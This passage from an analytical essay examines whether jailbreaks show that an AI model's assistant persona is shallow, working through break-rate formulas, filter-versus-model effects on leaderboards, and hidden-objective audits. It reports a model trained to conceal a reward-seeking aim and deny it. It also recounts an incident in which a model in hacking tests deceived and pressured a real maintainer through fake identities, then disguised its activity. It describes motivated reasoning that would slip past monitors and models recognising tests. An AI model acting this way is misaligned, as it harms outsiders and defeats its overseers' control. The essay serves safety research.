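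The same experiment on a base model gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad characters rarer but also more distinct from the good one, and therefore easier to elicit with the right text. However, disagreeableness is very different from weapons advice, and the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for whatever bad character the original model contained. The institute's later results fit the general prediction that some break exists, but its experts spent hours on well-defended systems, far more effort than three sentences take.

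The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The network really does behave like a mixture, and the bad character in it has some weight and stays bad whatever the prompt.
- Every further sentence keeps favouring the bad character by at least β on average, however long the prompt already is.
- The network treats all of this text as evidence about who is speaking, and updates on it as Bayes' rule prescribes.
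- The attacker can write text that is typical of the bad character, and enough of it fits into the model's context window.
- Nothing else intervenes, such as a filter that reads the prompt or a refusal mechanism that works separately from character.

Commercial systems clearly violate the last of these. The third is doubtful too, since a network may learn in post-training to give a user's text less weight as evidence about the Assistant. Under the theorem, a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker may not find it, especially one who can't retrain a copy of the model and so can't easily get text from its bad character.

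The first assumption is the easiest to satisfy, at least with respect to weight. Language models give almost every possible text a probability above zero, so α is unlikely to be exactly zero for any character that people can describe. A model whose bad characters had a combined weight of one in a trillion would have a very deep persona, as measured by weight, and the theorem would still apply to it. If deep and shallow personas both break, a break is almost no evidence of which kind a model has.

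The length of the attack could tell us more. Turning the formula around gives

α = 1 / (1 + e^(βn))

A tester who knew β could estimate the bad character's original weight, α, by finding the number of sentences, n, after which the model's answers came equally often from each character. This would work only on a model without filters, and only for attacks that displace the assistant by piling up examples. If the attack deceives the assistant instead, n measures how long a convincing lie has to be, and α is irrelevant.

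### What the hours and dollars measure

The published figures measure the time or money people spend finding an attack against a complete system, not lengths of text. Several comparisons suggest that how much they spend depends mostly on the filters.

Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute's experts needed five hours to break one model on biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. The same assistant handles both subjects, so the depth of its persona is unlikely to explain a 30-fold difference. The institute's explanation, that developers often build monitoring systems for only one category of harm, is more plausible. Developers may also concentrate refusal training on biology, but that too would protect one subject rather than reflect the assistant's whole character.

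Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone with a model's weights can run it without a filter, but they can also write the start of its answer or retrain it. The difference therefore reflects these extra ways to attack as well as whatever protection filters add.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort developers put into defences. This is weak evidence against the idea that a persona automatically deepens as models understand more, although the competition didn't measure personas directly.

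With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's system as a whole became stricter, while the assistant's own refusals stayed level or weakened slightly. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. But when it ran jailbreaks on the model alone, without the full set of production safeguards, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. On severe biology requests, the model's own share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. The assistant's own refusals can also improve, as they did in the later Astra model.

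An automated attack on the same model shows the separation more clearly. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of realistic cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Apparently the model would do most of this work anyway, and the jailbreak mainly served to get past the blocks. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after further fixes. Nothing in these results suggests that the assistant became more principled as its score fell from 10% to zero.

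OpenAI sensibly concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and finding a new trick for each would soon become impractical. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a useful measure of security, but it would be useful for measuring persona depth only if testers had first removed the other defences.

### One score, two defences

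Let m be the share of attacks that a filter misses, and f the share of those that the model then answers. An outside tester sees only the product:

break rate = m · f

Suppose one system's filter misses 1% of attacks and its model answers 60% of those, for a break rate of 0.6%. Another system has no filter, so every attack reaches its model, which answers 6% of them, for a break rate of 6%. On a leaderboard, the filtered system looks ten times safer, even though its model is ten times as likely to answer an attack that reaches it.

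Even a tester who knew both m and f could misjudge the model, because the attacks that reach it aren't a random sample. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 attacks on the filtered system, the filter stops 99,000 and the model answers 600 of the remaining 1,000. Without the filter, the same model might have answered only 6,000 of the 100,000, if the attacks subtle enough to get past the filter were also the most likely to work on the model. That matches the unfiltered system's record exactly, so the two systems could be running identical weights.

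Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written attacks about twentyfold without any change to the model they guarded. FAR.AI's leaderboard also measures complete systems, because the researchers reached every model through its developer's API. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reflect well on those products, but they don't show that Grok 4.5 has a shallower persona than either.

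Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 385 combinations that succeeded against Grok displaced the assistant. A single combination could include a persona, a false claim of authority and an encoding, and so work on several layers at once, and FAR.AI withholds details of the successful attacks from the public version.

### Rankings of refusals

The same problem affects benchmarks that count refusals. In May 2026, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic's *RefusalBench* tested 19 frontier models on 141 prompts about biological research. The prompts came in sets of three, with the same task framing but different levels of biological risk: benign, borderline and dual-use (able to serve good or harmful ends). On identical prompts, the models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

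The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through other services, although a more cautious analysis gives a range of about 6 to 78 times. Of Anthropic's outright refusals, 99.8% had the same safety-policy reason code. Brkic and colleagues attribute the effect to how they accessed the models rather than to the models' weights. They think the uniform code is more consistent with a small set of standard refusals than with a model reasoning about each case.

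We would expect this if a filter stopped most of the requests before the assistant could consider them. But one broad code can't show that a filter did so, because a model that declined every request after careful thought could also have "safety policy" as its reason each time. Anthropic's stop code doesn't separate the two cases either. A much better test would be to send the same prompts to the same weights with looser filters, as Anthropic provides for vetted users of its Mythos models.

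A high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement, whichever layer produces it. Grok 4.20 was the best model in the study at telling levels of risk apart, but it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. It scored 0.787 on a measure that subtracts the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for risky ones. A count of refusals also doesn't show that nine of 18 models tended to hedge and then help with dual-use prompts.

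The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), partly corrects for this by also rewarding models for answering harmless requests. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open models on local machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, and it makes sense for that purpose, since someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't install a filter first. But m is then 1 for every open model and may be far lower for a closed one, so an open model could rank below a closed one even if its own refusals were stronger. In its launch article, Artificial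 Analysis discusses blocks by the service separately from refusals by the model, and that split is more useful for comparing assistants than the overall score.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the ratings that security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broad its scope is and how easily people can deploy it. These criteria are close to those in the earlier draft that Anthropic published when it brought back Fable 5, and they too leave out which layer failed.

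### Scoring the layers separately

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) proposes a more detailed report than a single success rate, sorting failures by the checkpoint that should have caught them. It found current defences strongest at checking the literal wording of the input, and weaker against attacks that disguise the user's intent or act on the output. But a checkpoint isn't the same as a layer, since a classifier and the assistant can both misread someone's intent.

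Cisco (2026) found that 15 closed models ranked differently depending on whether the attacker had one message or a whole conversation. It recommends that developers publish success rates for each type of attack, and it recommends a review of any model whose single-message and whole-conversation rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Rates for each type of attack would at least show whether a model is vulnerable mainly to disguised requests, role-play or gradual pressure.

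OpenAI publishes separate figures for its model and its monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe biology requests in one test, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of dangerous biology cases in another. Multiplying these rates gives only a rough estimate of the combined failure rate, about 0.3%, because they come from different sets of prompts and the calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make their mistakes less alike, which should help, though subtle requests may still get past both.

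A developer could avoid these guesses by running the same attacks on the same weights with the filters on and then off, and publishing both success rates for each kind of attack.

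## Which attacks bear on whether verifying the persona verifies the model

A developer that has tested the assistant thoroughly would like to conclude that the whole model is safe. That conclusion depends on assumptions about the rest of the network. A jailbreak is evidence against the conclusion only if it shows that one of those assumptions is false, and many successful jailbreaks don't.

### What a test of the assistant takes for granted

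Suppose testers have measured h_A, the share of conversations in which the assistant does serious harm. The rate for the whole model is

H = q_A · h_A + Σ_c q_c · h_c + r

Here q_A is the share of conversations in which the assistant is in charge, and q_c is the share in which some other character c is. That character does harm at rate h_c, and r is the harm done by any goal-directed process outside all the characters. Testing the assistant tells a developer h_A and nothing else, so h_A is a good estimate of H only under these conditions:

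- The assistant stays in charge on the inputs that occur in use.
- The other characters that an input can reach are bounded, so that they add little to the total, or testers have checked them too.
- No goal-directed process lies outside the characters.

An example with invented figures shows how much the second condition can matter. Suppose the assistant does harm in one conversation in a million, while another character takes over in one in 10,000 and does harm in a tenth of those. That character causes harm ten times as often as the assistant, so a developer who stopped the assistant from ever doing harm would prevent only about 9% of the harmful conversations.

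The shares also depend on who writes the inputs. Among ordinary users q_c may be tiny, but an attacker chooses inputs to bring it as close to 1 as possible. Skilled testers nearly always find a break eventually, so a developer can't rely on a small q_c against a determined attacker and needs either harmless characters or something outside the model that stops the harm.

The main kinds of attack test different parts of this question. In the table, "corruption" means attacks that disrupt the network's portrayal of the assistant, such as those using optimised gibberish.

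| Kind of attack | Condition it tests | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter evasion | None | Whether the assistant would have refused the plain request |
| Deception | None directly, since the assistant is still in charge, but it may show that testers put h_A too low | Whether the model would have stopped if it had known the truth |
| Displacement | Whether the assistant stays in charge, and what other characters do when it doesn't | Whether the new character wants anything that the prompt didn't ask for |
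| Corruption | Whether the assistant stays in charge on inputs that ordinary users would almost never write | Whether anything changed apart from the refusal |
| Retraining | None for the original weights, because the result is a different model that needs its own tests | Whether a user who can't change the weights could get the same behaviour |

No single attack in the table tests the third condition well. A good test would need many attacks of different kinds, to see whether the same unrequested aim keeps appearing in unrelated characters.

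### How much a break should change anyone's mind

A break supports the view that a persona is shallow only if it is more likely when the persona is shallow than when it is deep. In odds form, Bayes' rule for a piece of evidence E is

P(shallow | E) / P(deep | E) = [P(shallow) / P(deep)] × [P(E | shallow) / P(E | deep)]

The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. "Shallow" here means that inputs can easily bring out characters with harmful aims of their own. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and testers with unlimited time then break the model. If that was 99% likely for a shallow persona and 97% likely for a deep one, the probability that the persona is shallow rises from 50% to

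0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 50.5%

Now suppose the testers displace the assistant and the new character pursues harmful aims without being asked. If that happens with 40% of shallow models and 5% of deep ones, the same even odds move to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

It would take about 100 independent breaks of the ordinary sort to shift the odds as far, and repeated attacks on one model aren't independent. If the testers displaced the assistant and looked for harmful aims without finding any, the probability of a shallow persona would fall to about 39%.

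The result depends heavily on the words "without being asked". Llama was following its prompt when it played an eco-extremist and recommended vandalism, and so was Qwen when it played a broker and supplied inside information. If the broker had started trying to get the user's own bank password, it would have been pursuing an aim the prompt didn't supply.

Testers also have to report how many conversations they tried, because the rate of harmful aims matters much more than the worst example. Suppose a deep model shows an unrequested harmful aim in 1% of conversations after displacement, because fiction contains many villains. A tester who runs 200 such conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A single alarming transcript chosen from a large number is therefore nearly as weak as evidence as a break found after unlimited search.

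Researchers could replace the invented figures with measured ones by building models whose persona depth they already know. They could start with the models that Su and colleagues trained to have an evil character. Testers who didn't know which models had been altered could displace the assistant persona in each and count the aims the model showed that no one had requested. The results might not carry over to a frontier model, because a planted character may be easier to bring out than one that arises by accident.

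### A hidden aim that the assistant denied

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an aim in a model to test whether auditors could find it. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used during training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

The researchers first trained the network on documents about some fifty invented quirks of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained the assistant to exploit all but a few of these quirks. The finished model exploited those few as well, so it had learned more than a list of habits. It seemed to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim, and it did not admit to it when asked.

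Four teams who didn't know how the model had been trained then searched it for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams, who could inspect the model's internal activity and search its training data, found the model's aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

A follow-up study compared auditing techniques with the aim already known. Two of them work much like jailbreaks. In one, the auditor writes the opening of the assistant's answer so that the assistant seems to have begun confessing. In the other, the auditor has the model write the *user's* side of the conversation, which sometimes revealed information that the assistant withheld.

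Apparently the characters shared the knowledge, but the training in secrecy affected only what the assistant said and not the user's turns. This is encouraging for auditors, who may be able to learn from one character what another is hiding. It also means that interviewing the assistant would have given the wrong answer, even though the network contained the right one.

The researchers had trained the aim in through the assistant's own answers, so the simplest description is that the assistant had a secret aim. The audit doesn't show that the aim belonged to anything outside the assistant, or that the other characters shared it. A user character could know that graders like chocolate without wanting to please them. The coin-toss experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives stronger evidence of sharing, because there the assistant's preferences influenced what the model wrote for the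 user character.

Supplying the opening of a model's reply can also lead it to invent a secret, as with Claude Opus 4's paperclips. In the audit, the researchers could check a confession against the training documents, and a preference for chocolate in recipes is too odd to be a stock answer. Auditors of an ordinary model have no such documents.

Haiku dates from 2024, but Dietz and colleagues have since used an "honest persona" to expose comparable planted behaviour in Llama 3.3. They trained that persona to report on the main model, whereas nobody had trained the user character in the audit to reveal anything.

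### Why finding nothing proves little

If π is the probability of a hidden aim before an audit, and s is the chance that the audit would find one if it existed, then after an audit that finds nothing the probability is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If π is, for illustration, 10% and the audit would catch three in four hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden aim to 2.7%. If the audit would catch only one in ten, the probability falls only to 9.1%.

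Three successes out of four teams is not a reliable estimate of s, because the teams' task was easier than a real audit in at least one important way. The training data contained written descriptions of the planted aim. An aim that arose by accident, because training happened to reward it, might leave no such documents. An outside tester with access only to the finished product is in the same position as the team that failed.

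Behavioural tests have limits too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) lists the range of scenarios and the models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its sabotage tests. A model can pass because it has no inclination to sabotage, because it has one that no scenario triggered, or because it realised it was being tested.

Even harm that has already happened is difficult to find. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant,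 and found no other cases of similar severity. The larger search is fairly strong evidence that such cases were rare in those records, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do if they had internet access and a hard task more often.

### The attack that nobody asked for

The most serious evidence about Claude Mythos 5 came from a test in which nobody was trying to jailbreak it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking exercises that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it normally did to measure the models' full ability, and had given the models access to the open internet so they could download tools.

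In ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In related activity, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and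 AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive people. AISI hadn't prohibited deception either, because it hadn't been clear to them that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise appear to the model to be unsolvable within the permitted bounds. That mistake can't fully explain why the model went out of bounds, because it also did so in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

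A jailbreak score would not have predicted this. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, which resisted all 1,500 combinations of techniques in FAR.AI's leaderboard test. That test measured whether people could get forbidden help out of a filtered product. In AISI's test, the request was legitimate and the harm came from how the model chose to carry it out. Fable 5's filters might have interrupted some of the steps, such as writing the malicious code, but they would not have changed the model's dispositions.

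### What the October analysis adds

In October, AISI published an investigation into the incident as a failure of alignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it said, in response to a separate question, that an attack would harm a real person.

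The researchers also examined how Mythos 5 justified itself. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often said the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 arguments for this claim that they considered clearly invalid. In about 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project that gave instructions to Claude, though human programmers who use AI tools commonly keep such a file. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a workable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

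Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the model to continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They describe their evidence for this cause as indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. In further replays, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on.

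It's unclear which of the three conditions failed here, if any did. The assistant may have controlled the model throughout but had a serious fault that its developer's tests missed. Long tasks may bring out a somewhat different character from the one that answers questions. Or post-training may have produced a mechanism that settles on convenient beliefs, which leads to harm without any character deciding to hurt anyone. This last possibility resembles the router view, in which something simple outside the personas serves an aim that none of them holds.

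The first explanation seems most likely, since people also reason this way when they badly want to finish something. But Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, which can't rule out the alternatives. Whichever explanation is right, an interview would have been a poor test, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly about the maintainer and still attack.

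The behaviour recurred in 100 simulated hacking challenges, where the researchers recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results.

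A low figure doesn't always reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

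AISI warns that the original incident involved a small number of events under unusual conditions, with filters off and internet access allowed. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating a rate for everyday use. Unlike a successful jailbreak for a forbidden recipe, though, it still shows a model doing serious harm-directed work that no user had requested.

### Contain the other characters or verify them?

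Some people who favour the operating system view think that developers can deal with persona-based jailbreaks through good safeguards and character training. On their account, nearly all the agency in a deployed model belongs to the assistant. Character training makes it harder to displace, and misuse filters catch most of what gets through. In terms of the earlier formula, training lowers q_c, and a filter that misses a share m of harmful exchanges reduces the other characters' contribution to

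m · Σ_c q_c · h_c

With the invented figures used before, a filter that missed 1% would cut the other character's harm from ten times the assistant's to a tenth of it, without anyone needing to examine that character. This position has real support. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis, which tracks how close a model is to its default persona, prevented more than half of harmful answers in two open models, and the best-defended products now take a lot of skill or money to break.

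The opposing view is that a developer must verify any character an input can reach. Users sometimes displace the assistant without meaning to, as in the conversations where Llama and Qwen encouraged people in distress or delusion, subjects that filters for weapons and hacking don't cover. Su and colleagues' models refused nearly all malicious requests until a trigger word appeared, so q_c can also be low in testing just because of which inputs the testers tried. Researchers can easily train a model to switch persona under a particular condition, and large-scale reinforcement learning might produce such a switch unintentionally.

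This demand can't be met literally, because a network can produce more characters than anyone can list. A workable version would test a sample of characters, chosen by how easily inputs can produce them and how much they differ from the assistant. But distance from the assistant is a poor guide to harmfulness on its own, since angels and demons were about equally far from it in Lu and colleagues' experiment and only the demons were especially harmful. Zhao and colleagues' finding that trained habits spread from the default persona to others gives some hope that good traits spread too.

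The disagreement is partly about whether safeguards work independently of the model's character. A filter that recognises instructions for a nerve agent does so whoever wrote them. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is less independent. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Such a monitor works best when the assistant reasons honestly, so it offers the least protection when the assistant's character is the problem.

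Containment looks adequate for deliberate misuse of a filtered service on subjects that the filters cover. It is much weaker for published weights and for agents that work unsupervised for hours. But if the assistant was responsible for the July incident, checking more characters might not have prevented it either. Longer and harder tests of the assistant would have had a better chance. AISI instead decided to restrict internet access and monitor runs as they happen, so that it no longer depends on a model staying within its limits.

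### Experiments that could settle more

To help determine whether a successful attack only got past a filter or also deceived the model, a developer or a trusted tester such as AISI can repeat it on the same weights with the filters off, alongside the plain request and a version that reveals the attack's purpose.

The tester should also record the model's position on the Assistant Axis just before the first word of the answer. A harmless role that lies equally far from the assistant is a useful control. Displacement is a good explanation if the attack moves the model a long way and capping its activity restores the refusal. It isn't a good explanation if the model answers while staying in the assistant's normal range, although a normal reading doesn't guarantee normal values, as Qwen's half-recovered broker suggests.

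After a jailbreak succeeds, the tester can ask unrelated questions to check whether the model still admits mistakes, gives careful medical advice and warns a user who is about to lose money. An assistant that only misunderstood one request should answer these as usual, while a callous character should do worse on all of them. The tester also needs to compare the answers with those from conversations of the same length and style in which no jailbreak succeeded, because long or strange conversations may change the answers by themselves.

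A fairly small experiment can test this if the effect is large. Suppose the model gives callous answers to 5% of such questions normally and 20% after a break. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a tester would need roughly 75 one-question conversations in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take more than 2,000 in each group, so testers could easily miss small changes.

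The same method could clarify the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues have already interrupted Mythos 5 after each turn to ask about the maintainer, and they could ask about unrelated matters at the same points. If the model became less honest only on questions that affected the task, motivated reasoning by the assistant would be the better explanation. A general decline in honesty would make a change of character during long tasks more plausible.

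A process outside the characters, such as a router that switches between them, is the hardest thing to test for. One approach is to train a detector on cases where the assistant knowingly lies, then apply it to a model built to mislead users by switching between honest characters, like the model that denied knowing about the 2024 Olympics. If the detector missed this second kind of deception, its finding no deception in a frontier model would be no evidence against a router.
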